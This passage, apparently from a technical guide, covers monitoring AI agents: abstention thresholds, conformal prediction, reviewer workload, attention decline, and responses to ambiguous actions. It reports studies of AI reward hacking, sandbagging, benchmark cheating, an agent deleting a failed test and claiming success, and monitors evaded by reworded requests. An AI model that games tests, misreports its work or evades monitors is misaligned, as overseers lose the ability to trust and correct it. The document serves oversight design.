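Operators also need to measure *m* and *f* on cases the monitor has handed over, because the handover can change how people judge. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 American clinicians. Each of them read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and chose treatments for up to three possible causes. For some patients an AI system gave its prediction for each cause. One group of clinicians saw every prediction. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were nearly all wrong. On these difficult decisions, the results were:

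| | Accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Wrong predictions withheld, with a message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding bad predictions stopped the overtreatment but not the missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to test that difference. Imaginary treatment decisions in a survey are quite different from reviews of agent actions. Still, if reviewers take an abstention to mean that the monitor found nothing, abstaining will raise the miss rate in the very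 cases where the operator wanted more care.

### Learning to defer

A monitor can account for its reviewers' weaknesses when deciding whether to abstain. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, call this learning to defer. They imagine a model that detects skin cancer but is poor at recognising tumours without pigment. Chow's rule would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should diagnose them itself despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues proved that Chow's approach is the special case in which the reviewer does equally well on every case.

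Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that when all mistakes are equally bad, the best possible rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. They also showed why it helps to train the classifier and the deferral rule together. Suppose an expert handles one group of cases perfectly, and a simple classifier can't learn both that group and another one. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on each. If it is trained with the deferral rule, it can be fitted to the second group while the expert handles the first.

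But "send it to whoever is likelier to be right" is a bad rule when misbehaviour is rare. In the running example, a monitor that calls every ambiguous action innocent is right 99.85% of the time, while the reviewer described above is right only about 95% of the time because they block some innocent actions. The rule would therefore never send the reviewer an ambiguous case, and all three bad actions would go through. Operators should instead use Mozannar and Sontag's more general formulation, which weighs each party's mistakes by how serious they are rather than comparing accuracy.

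Learning to defer also requires records of both the reviewers' decisions and the correct answers. Such records are hard to get, so Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers. An operator with only a few dozen reviewed cases of real misbehaviour can estimate the reviewers' overall miss rate, but probably not how it varies by type of action.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a way to set the abstention threshold with a mathematical guarantee. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a version that works as follows:

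1. The operator collects labelled cases that played no part in training the monitor.
2. For each case, the operator computes how badly the true label fits the monitor's output, for example as 1 minus the probability the monitor gave to that label.
3. The operator sorts these scores and picks a cut-off. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, it is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new action, the method returns the set of all labels whose scores are no higher than the cut-off.

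*Careful Judge* (2026) builds an abstention rule on sets of labels, each of which may contain "innocent", "misbehaviour", both or neither. If the set has one label, the model decides. Otherwise, a person reviews the case.

The set will contain the true label in at least 90% of new cases, provided the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Cases drawn independently from the same source are exchangeable. The guarantee holds however poor the monitor is, because a poor monitor produces more sets with both labels.

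The guarantee is an average over all cases, so it offers little protection when misbehaviour is rare. In the running example, a monitor that always answers "innocent" is right for 99.99% of actions, so it would meet a 90% target while missing every misbehaving action. Calibrating separately for each label fixes this by ensuring that the sets contain "misbehaviour" for at least 90% of misbehaving actions. This requires at least 9 labelled misbehaving cases, or 99 for a 99% target, and they must resemble the misbehaviour the monitor will meet. According to *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), no method can extend the guarantee to every individual input without returning sets too wide to be useful.

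The 90% figure doesn't apply to the cases the monitor decides, either. Sets with both labels are always right, so all the mistakes are in the other sets. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) addresses this by choosing thresholds that, with high probability, limit the error rate among decided cases. This method also requires human-labelled cases from the same source as the new ones.

The guarantee can fail completely if the new cases come from a different source than the calibration data. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) calibrated language models on one network traffic dataset and tested them on another. Two of the models gave the right answer 77–78% of the time, yet their sets never contained it, because the cut-off had been set for the higher confidence they showed on familiar traffic. Nearly all the sets were empty, which an operator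 could notice without labels. Empty sets should be rare, so a run of them is a good reason to stop relying on the monitor and recalibrate.

The source can also change because people deliberately try to evade the monitor. In a test of safety monitoring in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), a classifier's accuracy fell from 79% on plain requests to 59% on requests reworded to get past safeguards. The paper's method, designed for changing conditions, kept coverage above the guaranteed level, but only by using larger prediction sets. A monitor using this method would therefore abstain more often.

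### How far to trust a language model's confidence

The cost-based band requires calibration, meaning, for example, that about 5% of the actions the monitor gives a 5% chance of misbehaviour really are misbehaviour. Choosing which cases to hand over requires only a good ranking, with mistakes concentrated among the low-confidence cases. Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking, or vice versa.

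Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested both on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, with six general-purpose language models and four models built for moderation. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Two of them, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-7B, had almost the same average gap between confidence and accuracy, about 13 points. But when each model judged only the half of items it was most confident about, Qwen's error rate fell from 14% to 4%, while OLMo's fell from 32% to 25%.

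Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct. Hu used temperature scaling, which divides the model's log-odds by a constant fitted on labelled cases, and cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. But the correction keeps the cases in the same order, so if the operator reviews a fixed share, the monitor hands over the same ones as before. Rabanser (2025) argues more generally in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on abstention, that calibration alone cannot repair a bad ranking.

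A correction fitted on a balanced test set also overstates the probability of misbehaviour when misbehaviour is rare. If half the test cases are misbehaviour, a calibrated score of 90% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. At the running example's base rate, that ratio gives a probability of only about 0.09%. An operator who put 90% into the cost formula would block far too many innocent actions.

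The models in Hu's main comparison are small and old, but newer ones can be badly overconfident too. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 1,000 legal questions, asking which holding (a court's ruling on a point of law) fitted a case. Even when it could abstain, the model chose a holding for 60% of the questions that had no correct option, with an average stated confidence of 91%. Its calibration error was 29 points, compared with 7 and 8 for two dedicated decision models. Ignoring answers with less than 90% confidence removed many of the wrong choices, so ranking answers by confidence was still informative, but finding that threshold required labelled data.

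The reliability of a confidence score depends on how the operator obtains it. Hu found that when models stated their confidence in words, it was better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers, but the probabilities ranked the answers better. Some commercial models don't provide these probabilities. Bachar and colleagues found that asking a model to reason step by step before judging inflated its confidence. They got better results from a small separate model trained on several signals to predict whether the verdict was right. One signal was whether the language model had reported missing evidence or a gap in the policy. That information also helps direct the case to someone who can resolve it.

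Agent monitoring may be a hard setting for all of this. In a small experiment with two older model families, confidence was informative on question-answering tasks but of little value on software engineering. That is only suggestive, and nobody should assume it holds for current models. For now, it seems reasonable to use a language model's confidence to decide which cases to review first, after checking the ranking on labelled cases from the same deployment. Using it as a probability in the cost formula requires recalibration at the deployment's own base rate. (Both uses assume that nobody is manipulating the score.)

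### Unequal effects on different groups

Abstention can raise average accuracy while lowering it for some groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained classifiers on five datasets of images and text and compared accuracy between groups as the classifiers abstained more. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, reducing the share of cases the classifier judged from 100% to 50% raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 65% to 75%. Accuracy on the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In a task of identifying hair colour in photographs, accuracy on the worst-served group fell as abstention increased.

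The cause is confident mistakes like case 5 in the table above. A classifier may learn a shortcut, such as recognising fluid around the lungs by the chest tube doctors use to treat it. It is then confidently wrong about untreated patients, who have the fluid but no tube. Jones and colleagues proved that, under fairly common conditions, abstention raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it otherwise. Training the classifier to do well on its worst group largely solved the problem in their experiments, but this requires knowing each person's group during training.

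The pattern isn't universal. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), a study of models that predict students' answers, abstention rates were nearly the same for all genders, at 19–22%, but rose with age, from 15–18% for younger pupils to 22–29% for older ones. Equal error rates and equal abstention rates can also conflict. The method in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) keeps every group's error rate under the same limit, but harder-to-classify groups then get fewer automatic decisions.

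Being sent to review can itself be a disadvantage. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) considers loan applicants from groups with thin credit histories. If the model abstains on them more often, they wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful discrimination under Britain's Equality Act. They think showing the reviewer the uncertain prediction with a warning is legally safer, but concede that it may not lead to better decisions. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians did worse when they saw wrong predictions than when the system withheld them, but those predictions carried no warning, so it is still unclear whether showing a prediction with a warning is better than withholding it.

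In agent monitoring, the disadvantaged group might be users who write their requests in a second language, or teams whose unusual tools were rare in the monitor's training data. If the monitor abstains on their actions twice as often, their work stops twice as often, even if they misbehave no more than anyone else. An operator can detect this by measuring coverage and error rates for each group, which the overall risk-coverage curve doesn't show.

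## Work out how many cases people can review

The cost formula assumes that an operator can buy any number of reviews at $5 each, and that reviewers are as careful at the end of the day as at the start. Neither is likely. In the running example, the monitor rates 2,003 actions as ambiguous each day. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes 167 hours. That would occupy 21 people for eight hours without a break, and together they would find at most three cases of misbehaviour.

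| Monitor's verdict | Actions a day | Review hours | Full-time reviewers | Misbehaving actions | Hours per misbehaving action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 106 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Ambiguous | 2,003 | 167 | 21 | 3 | 56 |
| Passed | 97,891 | 8,158 | 1,020 | 1 | 8,158 |

Each reviewer of ambiguous actions would see a case of misbehaviour about once every seven working days. With the error rates assumed earlier (30% of misbehaviour missed and 5% of innocent actions wrongly blocked), the team would block about two bad actions and 100 innocent ones a day. So 98% of the reviewers' blocks would be mistakes, even after five minutes' thought on each case.

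Twenty-one reviewers is also too few in practice. They can handle 2,016 cases a day, only 13 more than arrive, so one day with 10% more cases than usual would leave a backlog that takes two weeks to clear. If the agents also run at weekends, the operator needs about 30 staff to have 21 at work every day.

Five minutes may be enough to review a single command, but not the record of a long task. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a hacking incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. METR had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had done, many of them millions of tokens long. A token is a piece of text that averages about three quarters of a word, so a person reading 250 words a minute needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens. METR had AI agents do most of the reading, which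 cost roughly $400,000, and warned that those agents were often unreliable and may have made errors that nobody caught.

### Why false positives dominate the workload

Computer security researchers faced this problem decades ago. Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that the false positive rate limits a system for detecting break-ins much more than the share of break-ins it catches does. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare break-ins are.

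The running example shows why. Only 5.7% of the monitor's flags are right. If it caught all 10 misbehaving actions instead of 6, that share would rise only to 9.1%. If it still caught 6 but flagged a tenth as many innocent actions, the share would rise to 37.5%. More generally, at least half of the flags are right only if

false positive rate ≤ detection rate × P(M) ÷ P(I)

With a detection rate of 60% and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the false positive rate can be at most 0.006%, or six wrongly flagged actions a day. Axelsson thought such a low rate might be unattainable in some cases. Similarly, halving the share of innocent actions that the monitor finds ambiguous would save 83 hours of review a day, however it classified the three misbehaving ones.

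Monitors that score well on tests can therefore be unusable. *hacktrace* (2026) reports a detector that catches 98% of shortcuts in AI-written code at a false positive rate of 1%. With 100,000 actions a day, 10 of them bad, those rates would produce about 1,000 false positives a day. A test's criteria for success can also allow more false positives than a review team could handle. Kezendirane counted a monitor as successful if, among other things, it flagged no more than 20% of honest failures. If 5% of innocent actions are honest failures, as assumed earlier, a monitor at that limit would wrongly flag 1,000 actions a day and occupy ten reviewers.

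The argument is much weaker when misbehaviour is more common, and the base rate depends on what the operator counts. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions at Transluce, an AI research organisation. About 2% contained severe cases of misrepresenting success, and about 2% contained severe evasion of monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that the tests were converted. Suppose an operator checks 10,000 whole sessions, of which 200 contain misbehaviour, with a detector that performs as well as the one in *hacktrace*. It would flag 196 bad sessions and 98 innocent ones. Reviewing them for half an hour each would take 147 hours, which is less than the team in the running example needs to find three bad actions. The real detector might do worse on Zhang's kinds of misbehaviour,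 and reviewing a session afterwards can't stop a deletion. But reviewing sessions looks like a far better use of people's time when an operator can still put the misbehaviour right the next day.

### How far AI can reduce the workload

A second AI model could screen the ambiguous cases before people see them. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 fairly cheap models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of responses to tasks, with one response in each pair misbehaving. The models missed between under 10% and about 70% of the misbehaviour, and those that missed less tended to flag more innocent responses. The correlation between the two error rates was only moderate (−0.54), and a few models did fairly well on both, so choosing the monitor carefully can help.

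Changing the instructions mostly reduced one kind of error but increased the other. When the monitors had to quote evidence for a finding of misbehaviour, they missed fewer open safety violations but flagged many more innocent responses. Operators are likely to want such quotations because they save reviewers time on each case, but operators should check that the extra cases don't use up the time saved.

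Training improved detection of familiar misbehaviour but sometimes worsened detection of other kinds. After training on insecure code, a small model missed none of it, down from 59%, with 3% false positives. But it then missed 86% of the coding cases in which a model exploited a loophole in the task. After training on all 153,581 examples, it still missed 70% of these cases, compared with 49% before any training. Like SudoBench, the benchmark leaves out unclear cases.

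Tests on long agent transcripts have given better results. METR (2025) published a dataset of 10,919 transcripts, including 103 in which an agent reward hacked without being prompted to. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 80–90% of the misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false positive rate, the strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused the task. But false positives rose as the models came closer to catching everything, and Hall and Thompson concluded that using them to catch nearly every case isn't feasible.

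If such an auditor examined all 100,000 actions in the running example, a 5% false positive rate would produce 5,000 false alarms a day, enough work for 52 reviewers. If it examined only the 2,003 ambiguous actions, it would send reviewers about 100 innocent ones along with most of the bad ones, and one person could nearly keep up. The auditor would probably do worse than this, because one monitor has already failed to classify these actions clearly. If it caught 60% of misbehaviour and wrongly flagged 30% of innocent actions, reviewers would still have 50 hours of work a day, and one of the three bad actions would never reach them.

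The measured rates may also be inaccurate. METR found its examples of reward hacking through anomalous scores, keyword searches and automated classification, so hacks that leave no such traces are probably underrepresented. It also estimated that about 6% of the transcripts it had presumed innocent without a manual check were mislabelled. An auditor that made no false positives could therefore appear to have a 5% false positive rate on those transcripts, so METR reported results only for transcripts that people had reviewed.

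Some reward hacking may not be recognisable from a transcript. *BenchShield* (2026) describes a small test in which a model labelled 40 transcripts without seeing records of what had happened outside the agent's view, such as how the agent had earned its score. The model missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. A flag was therefore slight evidence that the run was legitimate (a likelihood ratio of 0.56). An operator with a monitor like this should give it better records before hiring people to review its flags.

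Hall and Thompson do recommend AI auditors for estimating how common misbehaviour is, which requires far fewer reviews. The operator corrects the share of cases flagged for the known error rates:

estimated share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

If the auditor catches 98% of misbehaviour, wrongly flags 5% of innocent sessions and flags 6.86% of all sessions, then an estimated 2% of sessions contain misbehaviour. But the false positive rate is also an estimate, and if it comes from about 1,000 innocent transcripts, as in METR's reviewed set, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 3.4%. That is precise enough to tell whether misbehaviour is common, but not to distinguish a base rate of 1 in 10,000 from zero.

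### What happens to reviewers' attention

People become less likely to catch a dangerous case as they review more cases. In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task with permission prompts to approve or reject. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. The automated check in Anthropic's coding agent blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

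Adding the testers' judgement to the check would have achieved little, because testers blocked only six of the 116 commands the check let through.

Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published it in an article announcing that the automated check would become the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not in their own codebases, so a bad command could not do them any harm. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker and less careful from the start. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many safe ones each side would have blocked.

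Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Among sessions that the company's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. Many of those rejections are probably about preferences rather than danger, but they suggest that people pay more attention to an occasional, substantial question than to many small ones.

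If the 21 reviewers in the running example caught only 13.6% of misbehaviour, together they would find one bad action every two or three days. Finding each one would take about 400 hours of work, and a missed bad action would have to cost about $25,000 before review was cheaper than letting ambiguous actions pass. Dedicated reviewers with five minutes per case ought to do better than testers who are trying to finish a coding task, but they would also see misbehaviour much less often, in about one case in 670.

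People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The blogger Vivian Voss summarises a 2005 *Nature* study by Jeremy Wolfe in which trained observers searched images for a target. They missed about 7% of targets when targets were common and at least 30% when they were rare, even if they had been warned about the effect. The 30% miss rate assumed earlier for reviewers may therefore be too low.

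According to Voss, between 85% and 99% of alarms from hospital patient monitors are false or need no action, and nurses stop responding to them. In the running example, 94% of the flagged actions are innocent, which is within that range. Among the ambiguous ones, 99.85% are innocent, which is above it. Nurses who ignore an alarm are usually right to, which makes the habit hard to break. Voss also notes that nobody has found training that prevents attention from declining over a long watch, so operators should probably spend their money on shorter shifts and fewer cases.

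### How blame for misses produces more reports

The number of cases sent to reviewers also depends on the consequences for whoever decides what to send. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the authorities, and face fines if they fail to report money laundering. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, Takáts (2006) found in a model that if the fines are too high, banks protect themselves by reporting transactions that are only slightly suspicious, and investigators learn less from each report.

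A simplified version uses the numbers from the running example and treats the actions as payments. Suppose a report costs the bank $50, and the bank pays a fine for every unreported payment that turns out to be laundering. It will report a payment if the probability of laundering times the fine is more than $50. The operator used the same comparison to decide when to buy a review, but with the actual harm instead of the fine.

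| Fine | Payments the bank reports | Reports a day | Share that is laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Flagged | 106 | 5.7% |
| $100,000 | Flagged and ambiguous | 2,109 | 0.43% |
| $10 million | All | 100,000 | 0.01% |

With the highest fine, the bank reports every payment, so its reports no longer help investigators tell one payment from another. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) explain in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* that concern about useless reports led American and European regulators to replace fixed reporting rules with a risk-based approach.

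Pressure can also produce useful reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Banks reported more after an inspection, especially if the authorities followed it up, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. Some banks may have been reporting too little, which would fit both this result and Takáts's model. In the table, the second row has three more cases of laundering found per day than the first. The third row has only one more than the second, but nearly 98,000 more reports.

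Training can give AI monitors the same bad incentive. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden misbehaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings looked, and then for success on targets with a planted behaviour. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare pairs of investigations worked better, but the training still had to include innocent targets to keep false positives low.

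An operator who disciplines reviewers for misses but never checks for wrongful blocks makes the same mistake. This gives reviewers a strong reason to block anything unclear or pass it to a manager. The operator should audit samples of both blocks and approvals, and count both kinds of error when judging a reviewer's work.

### Starting from the number of reviewers

Two reviewers can review 192 cases a day, whatever number the cost formula gives. If they pick ambiguous actions at random, they will find a bad one every three or four days. If the monitor's ranking puts half of the misbehaviour in the top tenth of actions, and the reviewers take their cases from that tenth, they will find about 1.4 bad actions a day, five times as many. The ranking should reflect the possible damage as well as the probability of misbehaviour. Related cases can also share a review. If 40 actions are unclear because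 nobody knows who owns a folder, one answer may settle them all.

The other 1,800 or so ambiguous actions still need a rule that doesn't depend on a reviewer. Without one, they either sit in a growing queue or get a few seconds' attention each, which makes the review a formality and gives a wrongdoer a reason to add to the queue.

The operator also has to find out how many cases a reviewer can handle well. One way is to plant known misbehaviour among the real cases, much as Anthropic's study did. Ten planted cases a day would take the two reviewers 50 minutes in total, and after a month the operator could estimate a miss rate of 30% to within about five percentage points. Planting cases would also make misbehaviour less rare, which might keep reviewers more alert if they can't tell which cases are planted. If misses rise sharply after the first 50 cases of the day, a reviewer can usefully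 handle closer to 50 cases a day than 96, and reviewing the whole ambiguous band would take 40 people instead of 21.

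## Choose what happens to an ambiguous case

The system has options besides passing or blocking the 1,800 or so ambiguous actions a day that no reviewer sees. It can allow an action and log it, ask the user what they meant, look up missing facts, wait, or run the action in a reversible form. It can also go further than blocking and punish the user.

The table compares some of these responses using invented costs. As before, there are 2,000 innocent ambiguous actions and three bad ones each day, and each bad action that succeeds causes $10,000 of damage.

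| Response | Cost per innocent action | Share of damage prevented | Total daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | $0 | 0% | $30,000 |
| Allow and log | About $0 | 30% | $21,000 |
| Ask the user | $2 | 80% | $10,000 |
| Run a reversible version | $0.50 | 80% | $7,000 |
| Send to a reviewer | $6 | 70% | $21,000 |
| Block | $20 | 100% | $40,000 |
| Suspend the user's account | $500 | 100% | $1,000,000 |

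For a log, preventing damage means helping the operator repair some of it later. Each review costs $5, and the reviewer wrongly blocks one innocent action in 20 at a cost of $20, so review costs an average of $6 per innocent action.

The best response depends on how much damage a bad action would do. If each did only $100 of damage, allowing and logging would be cheapest, because every precaution in the table would cost more than the total damage from the three bad actions. Running a reversible version becomes cheapest at about $670 of damage per bad action, and blocking at about $65,000. For actions that have no reversible version, such as sending an email, asking the user is cheapest when the damage is between about $1,700 and $60,000 per bad action.

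Asking users is worth the interruption only if they think about the question. If they stopped only 13.6% of bad actions, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, asking would cost $29,920 a day, hardly less than letting everything through. Asking also offers no protection when the user is the wrongdoer, which is one reason to pay for a reviewer. Control protocols, which are procedures for getting useful work from an AI model the operator doesn't trust, likewise send borderline outputs to closer checking or replace them with a safer substitute.

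The table leaves out looking up facts and waiting because they only postpone the choice. Waiting protects people only if somebody uses the time. For example, a day's notice before old branches are deleted gives colleagues a chance to object.

### Asking the user or the operator

Stating what is allowed helps the agent as well as the monitor. Yang and colleagues had three coding agents repeat 128 operations tasks after adding the permitted scope to each request. They again took the scope from the answer key. Between 13 and 54 of each agent's tasks had ended with out-of-scope changes under the original wording. With the scope stated, no agent even proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%.

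Operators can't rely on agents to ask when a mistake would do the most harm. In the tests of vague instructions by Ji and colleagues, agents asked more often as the target became less certain, but they hardly reacted to the stakes. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would affect a shared or production system. The researchers explain that an unclear target gives the agent a specific question to ask ("which branch?"), while danger alone doesn't. The surrounding software also affected the results. The same small OpenAI model asked in 32% of runs inside Codex and in 10.5% inside another coding tool, perhaps because Codex makes asking easier. The monitor or the software should therefore enforce the rule that an unclear and destructive action requires a question, so that the rule doesn't depend on the agent's caution.

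When a vague rule causes the ambiguity, the operator should clarify the rule once instead of having the system ask every user. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested this with models that return a probability for each rule an action might break. One-sentence rules caught hazards fairly well but interrupted a lot of harmless work. Adding examples of what each rule did and didn't cover improved both results. With the examples, the model Jev 1.14 caught 98.2% of hazards, up from 89.3%, and interrupted 4.8% of 252 harmless actions, down from 30.6%. Beno's company sells an approval product, AI models wrote the test cases, and the scoring left out labels that the evidence couldn't settle. The test shows that clearer rules leave fewer ambiguous cases, but it doesn't show how to handle the ones that remain.

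### Getting better records

Sometimes a case is ambiguous only because the monitor is looking at the wrong record. *SudoBench* provides a small example. It sorted agents' refusals by whether they mentioned missing authorisation, and in one family of tests, 37% were too ambiguous to sort. When the researchers repeated those tests and kept the full text of each reply, most of that ambiguity disappeared.

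*BenchShield* describes a larger test of agents that may have cheated in benchmarks. One task was to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer. In one run, the agent inferred the answer from the records. In another, the agent found the benchmark's hidden answers in a public code repository, downloaded them and converted them into the required format. Both runs received the same score, and nothing in the submitted file showed where its contents had come from.

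BenchShield adds records from the system that runs the benchmark, such as which files the agent could reach, what it changed, what went into the scoring and where the score came from. These records are needed because a transcript can show an agent tampering with a file without showing whether the scoring program read it. For each run, BenchShield reports that the run was clean, that the task was exploitable but the agent didn't exploit it, that the agent broke the rules, or that the evidence is inconclusive.

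| Type of run | Clean | Exploitable, not exploited | Violation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, safe task (34) | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, exploitable task (50) | 0 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Exploit (60) | 0 | 2 | 50 | 8 |

BenchShield gave a verdict on 126 of the 144 runs, and about 96% of those verdicts were correct. Without the extra records, a model was right only 36% of the time. The exploits were replays of ones people had already identified, so new kinds of cheating may be harder to detect. The full analysis costs $5 to $10 a run, about as much as the human review in the running example, although the part that needs no AI model takes under two minutes.

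In this test, inconclusive verdicts were almost useless for telling exploits from honest runs. They occurred in 13% of exploits and 12% of honest runs, a likelihood ratio of 1.1, with an interval from about 0.5 to 2.7. BenchShield defines the verdict as a limitation of the evidence rather than a finding about the agent, and these results support that definition. An operator who gets such a verdict should find out which record is missing.

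### Running the action where someone can undo it

A monitor can also learn what an unclear command does by running it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a system called Caper that does this in four steps:

1. It saves a copy of the isolated environment in which the agent is working.
2. It runs the command with outside network access switched off, and records file changes, attempted connections and reads of sensitive files.
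3. It gives a language model a short report of these effects, along with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, the system restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

This helps because the same command can be harmless in one project and disastrous in another. A user might ask an agent to remove old build files and rebuild a program. The standard command for this runs instructions stored in the project, which might delete only the build files or the entire source code.

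Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary request leads the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The results for the same approving model were:

| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Request, command and history | 17.6% | 61.8% |
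| The same, plus a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but the model was still so uncertain that it blocked most of the harmless twins. Observing the effects removed nearly all of these wrongful blocks. The sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command, so the $0.50 in the cost table may be too high.

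It matters who decides whether to undo the change. Wu and colleagues also tested a system that shows the agent its changes after each command and lets the agent decide whether to reverse them. Harm occurred in 35% of the dangerous tasks. The agent reversed nothing in 36 of those tasks, and 33 of the 36 ended in harm.

Caper can restore only what is inside its saved copy. It cannot recall a message or restore a branch on a colleague's server, so it switches off the network first. Operators can often make such actions reversible in another way, for example by having the agent back up remote branches before deleting them. An attacker could also write a tool that detects the test environment and behaves well there, or that delays the damage. Wu and colleagues didn't test Caper against either tactic.

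### Whether a precaution needs less evidence than an accusation

Suppose a response costs an innocent party *C*, and prevents harm *H* if the action is bad. With *p* as the probability that the action is bad, the response does more good than harm on average if *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

An ambiguous action in the running example has a *p* of 0.15%, so a precaution is worth taking if it costs an innocent party less than about 1/667 of the harm it prevents. If the harm is $10,000, the limit is $15, which allows a $2 question but not a $20 block. If a company is considering dismissing an employee over the action, and a wrongful dismissal costs the employee $50,000 while a justified one saves the company $10,000, the company needs to be at least 83% sure that the employee misbehaved.

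So a precaution usually does need less evidence, but only because it usually does less harm. A bank that froze every payment for a day would be taking a precaution, but it should have much better evidence than a manager who gives someone an informal warning.

An accusation also requires more proof than a decision to block. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it was overeager, it made an honest mistake, it followed hostile instructions in something it had read, or it was pursuing a goal of its own. Blocking the action is right in all four cases, so the monitor doesn't have to work out which one applies, but anyone assigning blame does. If one bad action in ten were deliberate, the probability that an ambiguous action was deliberate would be only 0.015%.

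Assigning blame is also usually less urgent than stopping an action. A monitor may have seconds to stop a deletion, but the operator can spend a week finding out who owned the branches before deciding whether anyone was at fault. An oversight system can often hold the action now and leave the question of fault open, so that both decisions don't rest on the same limited evidence.

The weak point of this approach is that people can later treat a precaution as an accusation. If a manager counts how often the system held up each employee's actions, every hold counts against the employee, even though nobody found them at fault. Operators should therefore record why the system stopped an action. Claude Code does a version of this. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, its list of recent denials excludes actions that it blocked for lack of a verdict.

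### How Claude Code's auto mode handles unclear actions

Auto mode, the automatic check in Claude Code, combines several of these responses. It first sorts actions, partly by how easily they can be reversed. Actions that only read files go ahead without review, as do edits to files inside the project, because users can inspect and undo them. The check reviews most other actions, such as shell commands and changes outside the project.

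Under its instructions, unclear authorisation counts as no authorisation. Anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A user who asks "Can we fix this?" hasn't authorised a fix. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which can overwrite work in a shared copy of the code, but "force-push this branch" does.

The review has two stages. A fast stage gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, under instructions to lean towards blocking. If it would block the action, a second stage reasons through the same material and makes the final decision. Anthropic's figures from March 2026 show how the second stage changes the error rates:

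| | Ordinary commands wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreach missed (of 52) | Synthetic data theft missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
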